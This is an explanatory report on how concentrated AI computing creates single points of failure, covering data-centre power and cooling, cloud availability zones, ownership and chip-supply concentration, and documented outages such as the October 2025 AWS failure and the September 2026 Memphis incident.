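# Concentrated AI computing as a single point of failure, and physical attack as a threat distinct from cyberattack

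## What is an AI data centre, and what makes one a single point of failure?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. When people use a chatbot or an AI coding assistant, their requests usually travel over the internet to one of these sites, most of which belong to a handful of companies. A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops a whole system because nothing can replace it in time. A data centre is one if machines elsewhere can't take over its services in time when it stops. Data centres have usually failed because of problems such as faulty batteries, software errors and cut cables, but in 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

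The main chips in an AI data centre are accelerators, processors built for AI calculations. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), many of them from the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own kind, the TPU. AI compute means these chips together with the power, cooling and networks that keep them working.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart. The largest in its database in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware alone can draw. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 1,037 MW. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,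 2026* (2026), these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five. A site that draws 1,000 MW in total uses as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Ordinary data centres are far smaller. In a survey by the Uptime Institute (2026), which studies the reliability of data centres, only 24 per cent had 30 MW or more of IT capacity.

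AI data centres also draw more power per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) for the Uptime Institute, found that the most common density is still 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW) per rack. An NVIDIA rack with 72 GPUs draws more than 100 kW, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and engineers are now designing for racks of a megawatt (MW). A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs roughly 150 MW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 140 MW for the first large site of Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI lists at the equivalent of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in September 2024.

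### From the grid to the user

The site gets its electricity from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. Transformers and other converters lower the voltage in stages, from thousands of volts at the site boundary to less than one volt at the chip. A bank of batteries along the way, called the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), takes over the instant the supply falters and supplies power until other backup, typically diesel generators, has started.

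If all of this works, users do not notice a grid failure. The Uptime Institute therefore counts the failure of the backup equipment, rather than of the grid, as the cause of an outage. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked operators for the most common causes of their power-related outages. UPS failures came first at 39 per cent, followed by failures of the transfer switches that move the load from one supply to another (34 per cent) and of the generators (28 per cent). When the backup fails, every chip behind it stops at once, and the stoppage outlasts the power cut because operators must restart systems, resynchronise data and repair whatever broke.

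A failed transformer cuts off power to the part of the site it feeds, and replacing it can be slow. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that average lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Some operators have turned to second-hand equipment or to suppliers with no track record in data centres, and the Uptime Institute's analysts believe this has contributed to several failures.

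The standard defence is to install more equipment than the site needs. An "N+1" site has one spare unit, and a "2N" site has a complete duplicate set. In the July 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44 per cent of operators mostly used 2N for power and 40 per cent mostly used N+1. Even so, 56 per cent of those who had suffered an outage of any consequence blamed power for the latest one, and 13 per cent blamed cooling, the next most common cause. Only 85 operators answered that question.

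An AI data centre can tolerate less delay in cooling than an ordinary one because it produces so much heat in so small a space. Air cannot carry the heat away fast enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and equipment outside the building releases it. Robb (2026) points out in *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* that even a brief interruption to cooling can force GPUs to slow down or switch off.

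A network inside the building connects the accelerators, and optical fibre connects the site to the rest of the world. If the outside fibre breaks, the chips keep running but users cannot reach them. Fibre and cable faults outside data centres were the leading cause of the 122 publicly reported outages that the Uptime Institute collected for 2025. The effect of a break in the internal network depends on the work the chips are doing.

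### Training and inference

Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. One campus may do both and may divide its chips among many jobs, so "training site" describes a use rather than a type of building.

In a large training run, tens of thousands of accelerator chips each process a share of the data, pool their results, adjust the model's parameters and start the next step together. No chip can continue until the rest have finished, so one failed chip stops them all. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Every machine then returns to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and re-establishes its connections, which takes up to 10 minutes. When it takes the full 10, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent,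 are left for useful work.

This can happen even when the chips are reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software accelerators use to communicate, cites an estimate for the links between servers and network switches. If each link runs for five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, before it fails, the first failure among 100,000 links should come after about 26 minutes (43,800 ÷ 100,000 hours).

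Meta partly remedies this by splitting the cluster into replicas of several thousand GPUs. When a chip fails, its replica drops out and catches up later while the others continue. In measurements with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80 per cent. Because Meta puts different replicas in different buildings, a training run might also survive the loss of a building, but Salpekar and colleagues designed the system to handle failed chips and servers. The buildings still have to be near one another, because a signal between GPUs in separate buildings already takes 30 times as long as one within a rack.

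A large training run therefore tends to stay on one campus. Epoch AI expected this to remain normal for about two years from late 2025, but called the forecast far from certain. By the end of the decade, a frontier training run may need more electricity than any single American power plant can generate, and Ostrovsky thinks developers could then link several sites by fibre.

How much work a developer would lose with a training site depends on how recent its checkpoints are and where they are stored. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends saving one every five to ten minutes, first to a local disk and then to durable shared storage. If a recent copy were stored elsewhere, the developer would lose only minutes of work, though finding another cluster of the same size could take months. If the only copies were on the campus, it would lose the whole run.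 People using the developer's existing models would not be affected.

Inference is much easier to move. A trained model is a file of numbers, and any suitable server that loads the file can answer users. Servers that generate text keep no lasting record of their own, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a failed one can be back in under a minute. Distance adds little delay, because a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes roughly 10 seconds to write a thousand words. A data centre in Texas can therefore run a chatbot for users in Japan if it has idle accelerators, which cost much more than copying the file.

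Operators take this into account to some extent when they build. Donnellan and colleagues report agreement that inference needs high resilience, but debate over how much training needs, since a training outage costs the developer money but doesn't affect customers. Some large training sites were built quickly, like cryptocurrency mines, with little backup. Newer sites seem to have more.

### Regions, zones and one invented company

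Larkspur, a small hypothetical company, sells a chatbot but owns no data centre. It rents accelerators from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large data centres and rents out computing. Larkspur has chosen one region, the provider's group of data centres in one geographic area. The region contains three availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres with separate power and networking, so an accident in one zone should not affect the others.

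The hyperscaler Amazon Web Services (AWS) separates the zones in each region so that one fire won't hit two of them, but keeps them within 100 km of each other so that copies of data can be synchronised within a few milliseconds, according to its white paper *AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries*. TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones* lists 123 AWS zones in 39 regions.

Larkspur needs 600 accelerators at its busiest hour and rents 200 in each of three zones. If a fire closes one zone, Larkspur relies on failover, which means moving work from a failed site to a surviving one, but it has only 400 accelerators in the two surviving zones. It can try to rent 200 more after the fire. To do that, it needs a working control plane, the software that starts, stops and directs the provider's machines, and 200 accelerators that other customers from the closed zone haven't already taken. Alternatively,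 it can rent 300 in each zone from the beginning, so that 600 are still running if one zone closes. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* recommends this kind of arrangement, partly because control planes are more likely to fail than the machines they direct. Machines that are already running carry on without the control plane. However, Larkspur has to rent 900 accelerators instead of 600, and the extra 300 are idle most of the time.

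All this planning assumes that the zones fail separately. A common-cause failure is the loss of several supposedly independent components through one event. The events AWS lists in designing its zones include power and water cuts, severed fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the Iranian strikes in 2026 disabled two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region. The same loss would leave Larkspur with 300 accelerators to do the work of 600. Software can also be a common cause, because zones may rely on the same control plane. Analysts at theCUBE Research stressed this weakness after an AWS outage in October 2025.

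A second region would protect Larkspur from both, but only if the company has prepared one in advance, because AWS doesn't copy anything between regions unless the customer arranges it.

### The levels at which a single point of failure can sit

Whether something is a single point of failure depends on the system in question, how long that system can go without it, and the level at which one examines the system. Larkspur's users will give up within a minute or so, whereas a training run can stop for a week and then resume.

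| Level | What fails | What could take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One accelerator, network link or UPS | A spare on the site |
| Building | Every machine under one roof | Other buildings with separate power and free chips |
| Campus | All the buildings, for instance through a shared grid connection | Another campus, though hardly for a very large training run |
| Region | All the zones, or the control plane they share | Another region that already holds the model and the data |
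| Company | One provider's regions together, through common software or a business collapse | A second provider, if the customer's software runs there |
| Chip supplier | Deliveries of new accelerators | Another make of chip, once engineers have adapted the software |

Redundancy at one level does not protect against failure at the level above. Duplicate generators and UPS units, for example, do not help if the whole campus is lost. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe data centres as large, fixed sites that depend on local power, water and data links. Not all outages fit neatly into these levels, however. Donnellan and colleagues find that outages result less often from a single failed part than they used to, and more often from interactions between software, networks and outside suppliers.

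Losing the chip supplier would take longer to have an effect than the other failures. If NVIDIA stopped deliveries, chatbots would keep working, but operators could not replace worn-out or destroyed GPUs or expand. Google and Amazon have some protection because they design their own accelerators. Meta, Microsoft and xAI mainly use NVIDIA's, according to Epoch AI, so a customer who splits its work between two cloud providers may still depend on one chip company.

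The largest AI campuses are growing quickly, which raises the stakes of losing one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months.

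## How concentrated is AI computing?

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. One can also measure concentration by the cloud provider that customers pay, the developer that uses the chips, the chips' location or their manufacturer, and the results differ a good deal.

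To add up different kinds of AI chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of them were running, because installation takes time.

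Epoch AI estimates the ownership shares from company accounts and analysts' figures. The shares leave out chips smuggled into China, though one estimate of more than 100,000 for 2024 suggests that including them would not change the shares much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that rents it out, so the shares don't show how much computing is used by some of the best-known AI developers, which own almost no chips.

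### Cloud providers and the concentration index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A hypothetical market with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent scores 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

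By that standard, ownership of AI compute is not highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google owns about 25 per cent, Meta about 10 per cent, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together about 36 per cent. The index for owners is between 1,200 and 1,500, depending on how those three companies' combined share is divided.

The cloud market as a whole has about the same score. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates for the third quarter of 2026 from Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm. Amazon had 26 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19, Google 16, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 each. SpaceX had 3 per cent, and many others had 2 or less each. The squares of all the shares add up to roughly 1,350. The five largest providers account for 1,325 of that, down from 1,435 a year earlier, so by this measure the market became less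 concentrated.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the cloud market has changed little since 2023. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), it was 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent in 2025. In 2026 it was back to 61 per cent. Over those three years, quarterly cloud spending rose from $68 billion to $168 billion.

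Synergy also measures money rather than hardware, and it counts all cloud services, not only AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was among the companies new to its top ten in 2026, with 2 per cent. Anthropic sells its services over the internet as a cloud provider does, but it runs them almost entirely on other companies' hardware, so its arrival lowers the index even though no hardware has moved. Microsoft also rents some of its AI compute from smaller, newer cloud companies and then rents it out again, so a customer that divided its work between Microsoft and one of those suppliers could have both halves running in the same building.

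### The developers and the machines they rent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent confidence intervals. CoreWeave, listed as one of OpenAI's suppliers, is a newer cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs.

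| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | SpaceXAI |

The five total about 6 million, probably less than half of the compute running at the time. Much of the rest does work that few people would think of as AI, such as choosing which posts and ads to show on Instagram. Smaller developers and users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also use some of it.

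The leaders' share is likely to rise. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20 per cent and grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and growth on that scale would require enormous amounts of money.

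Both companies have been adding suppliers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangements, based on the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and between May and October 2026 it also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic has written software that assigns work to four makes of chip across these clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier. According to the prospectus, this software took years of investment, so a small company could hardly copy it.

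Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. They need accelerators for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". This would matter most in a shortage. If a disaster destroyed a large site, its tenants would need replacement chips from companies that might want those chips themselves. Even without a disaster, supply was tight in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 per cent by May.

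To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic has started Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the computing. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. The programme should give Anthropic more say over who gets the chips, but it does not necessarily spread them farther apart.

### Campuses and counties

A developer with several suppliers can still have much of its compute in one place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. That is about 40 per cent of Anthropic's estimated total, but because the total is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to a little over half. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably added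 another 200,000.

SpaceXAI was even more concentrated. Its two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the compute the company used. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The deal spread Anthropic's compute across more places, but two rival developers now depend on the same city.

No single campus is nearly as important to the world as a whole. The 470,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle were 3 or 4 per cent of the AI compute then running worldwide. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth in a year. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If both trends continue, the largest campus's share of the total will stay about the same or perhaps rise slowly.

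Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW that year, and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

Less is known about whole districts, because there is no reliable index of AI compute by location. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not cover location, and its catalogue of large sites covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. The best-known cluster, in Northern Virginia outside Washington, has more data centres than any other area in the world, though most were built for ordinary cloud work. Columbus, Ohio, is a newer cluster. *Data Centers 2026*, an article in the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, cites an estimate that Google's sites around Columbus exceed 1,000 MW, about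 half of it for AI. Meta has a large campus nearby.

Neither the ownership figures nor the cloud rankings would reveal that Google and Meta are neighbours there. An invented comparison shows how far apart the index by company and the index by place can be:

| Arrangement | Index by company | Index by place |
|---|---|---|
| One owner with ten equal sites, far apart | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten equal owners, all in one county | 1,000 | 10,000 |

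A competition authority would worry about the single owner, but a flood or a regional grid failure would remove only a tenth of that owner's capacity and could stop all ten companies in the county. A bankruptcy or a faulty software update could stop all of the single owner's capacity but would affect only one of the ten companies. Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, would be exposed to floods and grid failures in the same way, on a small scale, if it split its accelerators equally between two providers in the same county. Its index by provider would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, but its index by place would stay at 10,000.

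The index can still help measure resilience if the units are chosen well. Suppose that one of the five companies in the earlier example fails, and that each company's chance of being the one that fails is proportional to its size. There is a 30 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent of the market, a 25 per cent chance of losing 25 per cent, and so on. The average loss is 22.5 per cent, which is the index of 2,250 divided by 10,000. The same calculation works for counties, power grids or chip factories, as long as everything inside a unit fails together and the units fail separately. However, it assumes that failures are accidental. An attacker trying to do the most damage would choose the largest unit, which in this example would mean a loss of 30 per cent.

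The index also doesn't measure spare capacity. Users might hardly notice the loss of the largest provider if the remaining companies had enough idle accelerators, but even a provider with a 5 per cent share would be hard to replace if every accelerator were in use.

### Chip designers and chip factories

The supply of chips is far more concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Google's TPUs accounted for nearly 4 million more, and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei supplied most of the rest. The index for chip designers is therefore above 4,600, over three times the figure for the cloud market.

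Google is the main exception to the dependence on NVIDIA. About three-quarters of its compute comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, while the other four hyperscalers have relied mostly on NVIDIA's GPUs. In China, Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the leading source of AI compute because export controls interrupted NVIDIA's sales there.

NVIDIA in turn depends on a few buyers. Its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Buyers of that size can order years ahead, which leaves small cloud companies with whatever supply remains.

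The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the leading AI chips designed by NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD, mostly in Taiwan, although it has also opened a plant in Arizona. Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and some of that runs on NVIDIA chips, so a concentration index by manufacturer would exceed 9,000. A developer that spreads its work over NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips is protected against trouble at any one designer, but hardly at all against a long stoppage at TSMC. Data centres already running would carry on, but the stoppage would hurt most if it coincided with the loss of a large site, because there would be no new chips to rebuild it with.

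### Why AI computing gathers in a few hands and places

Few companies can afford to compete in AI computing. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the 14 largest listed data-centre operators were on course to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure averages more than $50 billion per company. Larger companies also have lower costs per machine, because designing a chip, or writing software to manage hundreds of thousands of them, costs about the same however many machines a company runs.

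Newcomers have nevertheless joined Synergy's list of the top 20 cloud providers, which now includes CoreWeave, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, its chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas. He expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge or sell their businesses.

Large training runs need fast links between chips, which keeps the chips on one campus. Inference does not need those links, but chips that have finished a training run can then serve users, and a company that has paid for a large campus will want to keep it in use.

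The need for electricity limits where data centres can be built. Few points on any grid can supply 1,000 MW to a new customer. Several companies may therefore build at once around a point that can, or in a place with room for their own gas turbines. Arnold counts more than 23,000 MW of data-centre IT capacity under construction worldwide, nearly 30 times San Diego's average demand.

Land, fibre and taxes also concentrate data centres in certain places. A campus needs a large, fairly flat site and good internet connections. Northern Virginia had those connections early because many networks met there in the 1990s, and each new data centre gave the next one more suppliers and trained staff. Many American states have offered to exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. For a company buying billions of dollars' worth of chips, the exemption can determine which of two neighbouring states gets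 the campus.

Local opposition to new data centres could either spread the risk across more places or concentrate it further. If districts that already have many data centres reject new ones, operators may have to build in places that have none. But if most communities refuse, operators will probably add buildings at sites where they already have permission. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

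### Do large providers make computing safer?

A company that moves from its own machine room to the cloud will probably have fewer and shorter stoppages. A typical company with its own machine room has one building, perhaps one generator, and a few staff who also have other duties. A hyperscaler has duplicate power supplies, security guards, and engineers on duty all night. It can also offer a customer three zones in one region and further regions elsewhere.

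In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each run their own machine room, and each room is down for ten hours a year, at different times. Together the companies lose 1,000 hours. If they all move to one provider that is down for two hours a year, they lose only 200 hours, and each company is individually better off.

However, all 100 now stop at the same time. If one online pharmacy is down, its customers can order from another, but if every pharmacy uses the same provider and it fails, they have to wait. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how long the shared stoppages last and how badly people need the service. Two hours a year is well worth it for most purposes. Losing all 100 for several weeks once in 20 years may not be, even if the average number of lost hours is lower than before.

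Good engineering therefore protects against everyday risks such as worn-out batteries, missed maintenance, a fire in one building or a burglary. It protects less against events that affect all of a provider's zones or customers, such as a fault in shared control software, a regional power failure, a financial collapse or a war. A customer can reduce some of these risks by paying for a second region or provider.

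The comparison with a machine room is also of limited relevance to the largest AI models. A hospital or a bank can run a small open-weight model on its own servers, but a frontier developer's whole service is too large for a machine room, so the realistic alternative to one very large site is several large sites. A hyperscaler may be better able to provide these than a smaller company that can afford only one campus. Google, with a quarter of the world's AI compute, could lose any one of its sites and keep most of its capacity. SpaceXAI owned about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in Memphis.

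## How does one failure reach the services that depend on it?

On 3 September 2026 an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis stopped its chatbot, Grok, for over three and a half hours. Claude failed at about the same time, and so did parts of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude models. It is uncertain whether the Memphis outage caused all three failures, but an AI application can fail because of a problem several suppliers away.

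The application sends each request over the internet to a model provider, often through a network company that filters out attacks. The provider runs the model in a cloud region, which consists of data centres that draw power from a grid. Suppose each of these five links (network company, provider, region, data centre and grid) works 99.9 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others. Each link is then down for about 9 hours a year, and the application is down for about 44 hours because it needs all five.

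A second supplier helps most if its chain is separate from the first's. For example, a travel agency might put Larkspur's chatbot on its website and keep another company's chatbot on standby. If each is down for 44 hours a year and their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If both companies rent machines in the same cloud region, any failure of that region stops both chatbots, and the agency has no chatbot for almost 9 hours a year, about 40 times as long. The agency may not know about the overlap, because it has contracts with the two chatbot companies but not with the cloud provider they share.

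### Three chatbots fail on one morning

Outages of single AI services are common, but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to fail together, as Walker (2026) observed on 3 September in *Widespread AI outage underway*. According to the incident records of Anthropic and SpaceXAI, their problems started within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 am Eastern time. OpenAI's errors began at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that the three outages overlapped for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. But OpenAI had a fix in place after 34 minutes and later recorded a second round of errors, so all three may have been failing at once for less than 93 minutes.

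Some evidence suggests that the Memphis failure caused Claude's outage. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 there for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor, the AI developer Reflection and SpaceXAI as users of the neighbouring site. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude's users received "overloaded" errors, which would be expected if Anthropic had suddenly lost machines. However, Anthropic blamed only an unspecified infrastructure issue, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. The evidence linking ChatGPT's problems to Memphis is much weaker. They began more than an hour after the others, and OpenAI attributed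 them to a routing error, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The next step, from model provider to dependent product, is better documented. Cursor attributed a disruption of 2 hours and 14 minutes to "an upstream Anthropic issue" in a status notice copied in Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026). Five Claude models were returning errors, so switching among them did not help. On 23 November 2026, errors affected every current Claude model for 1 hour and 18 minutes. Anthropic reported a fix after 18 minutes, but service took another hour to look normal, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

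Such faults often lie in the machines and networks below the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was their main cause in services that run language models. In March 2026 a network fault inside Anthropic's infrastructure disrupted two Claude models for nearly ten hours. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) explains that engineers ended the incident by moving the work to healthy infrastructure, which was possible only because Anthropic had some available.

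### Northern Virginia, October 2025

The best-documented example of a failure spreading through a cloud region began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a software fault in the Northern Virginia region.

The fault affected the domain name system (DNS), which turns the name of a service into the numerical addresses of its machines. AWS has a program that keeps the DNS entry for DynamoDB, its database service, up to date. A copy runs in each of three availability zones, so that a fire in one zone cannot stop the updates. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it installed that list, a second copy installed a more recent one, which the slow copy then overwrote. The second copy then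 ran a routine clean-up and deleted the slow copy's older list, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

Separate zones did not protect against this fault, because all three copies could change the same entry. The fault could arise only because there was more than one copy.

DynamoDB was working again after about three hours, but by then the failure had spread to other AWS services that rely on it. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses DynamoDB to check on the physical machines that host them. Without those checks, EC2's management software gradually lost its claim on the machines. When DynamoDB recovered, the software tried to reclaim so many machines at once that it stalled. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers restarted the software in stages.

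The recovery then caused further trouble. EC2 could start new servers, but a backlog delayed their network settings. A program that checks the health of servers could not reach some of them, so it took them out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover, which removed working capacity. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic failover, and connections recovered.

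Servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI company with enough of them could have kept answering users if it did not need DynamoDB or another affected service. A company that adds servers every morning as its users wake up would have run short, because EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 pm. Converge Digest lists more than 75 affected AWS services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was also down for hours.

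Some of the disruption reached regions where nothing had broken. For about an hour and a half, customers using certain kinds of login could not sign in to the AWS management console in other regions. Customers everywhere also had trouble with Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, because a defect made it look up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a different system then sent it invalid account data, which locked out legitimate customers. Even if Larkspur had kept machines on standby in a healthy region, its engineers might have been unable to sign in and start them.

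The same region had an hours-long outage four years earlier that also began with DNS errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). After the 2025 outage, AWS turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it.

A shared dependency can also lie between the user and the cloud. On 18 November 2025 an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. ChatGPT and Claude both became hard to reach, although they come from rival companies and run mostly on different machines. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours.

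### What users do when AI stops

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cloudflare outage as a sign of how heavily people now rely on AI at work. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without it for four working days. Some participants postponed tasks until the study ended or abandoned them. Others accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in unpolished English. One worked overtime, and a few asked other people for help, which they found better than the AI's.

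The study's ten volunteers knew when their AI would come back, so their experience is a limited guide to how an unexpected outage would affect a company. The study may also understate the disruption, since one participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of companies that had just released news. Evidently some investors who relied on ChatGPT had no other tool ready.

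Complaints are a cruder measure. Users filed 314,996 reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026 on Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Much of the increase in reports may reflect Claude's growth. ChatGPT's median daily count of reports fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, even as its audience grew, so its reliability probably improved.

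A person with two chatbots open in a browser can switch easily, but a business application needs software that redirects its requests, and Ticong points out that engineers must set this up before the outage. Users who switch also add load to the service they move to. On 2 March 2026, Claude failed for part of the morning after a campaign against OpenAI's military work had brought it a wave of new users. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the extra traffic may help explain the failure. That wave came from a boycott rather than an outage, but an outage could send users to a rival much faster. The failure of one AI service could then bring down another that shares none of its equipment.

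### Data centres and the grid

A power cut can stop a data centre if the backup fails. Data centres can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it all at once.

*Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, describes one such failure in Virginia. At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic switches at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. The grid's protective equipment worked correctly and did not disconnect any customers.

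The data centres disconnected themselves. Their uninterruptible power supplies can cover a single dip and then return the load to the grid. But many sites also count dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW.

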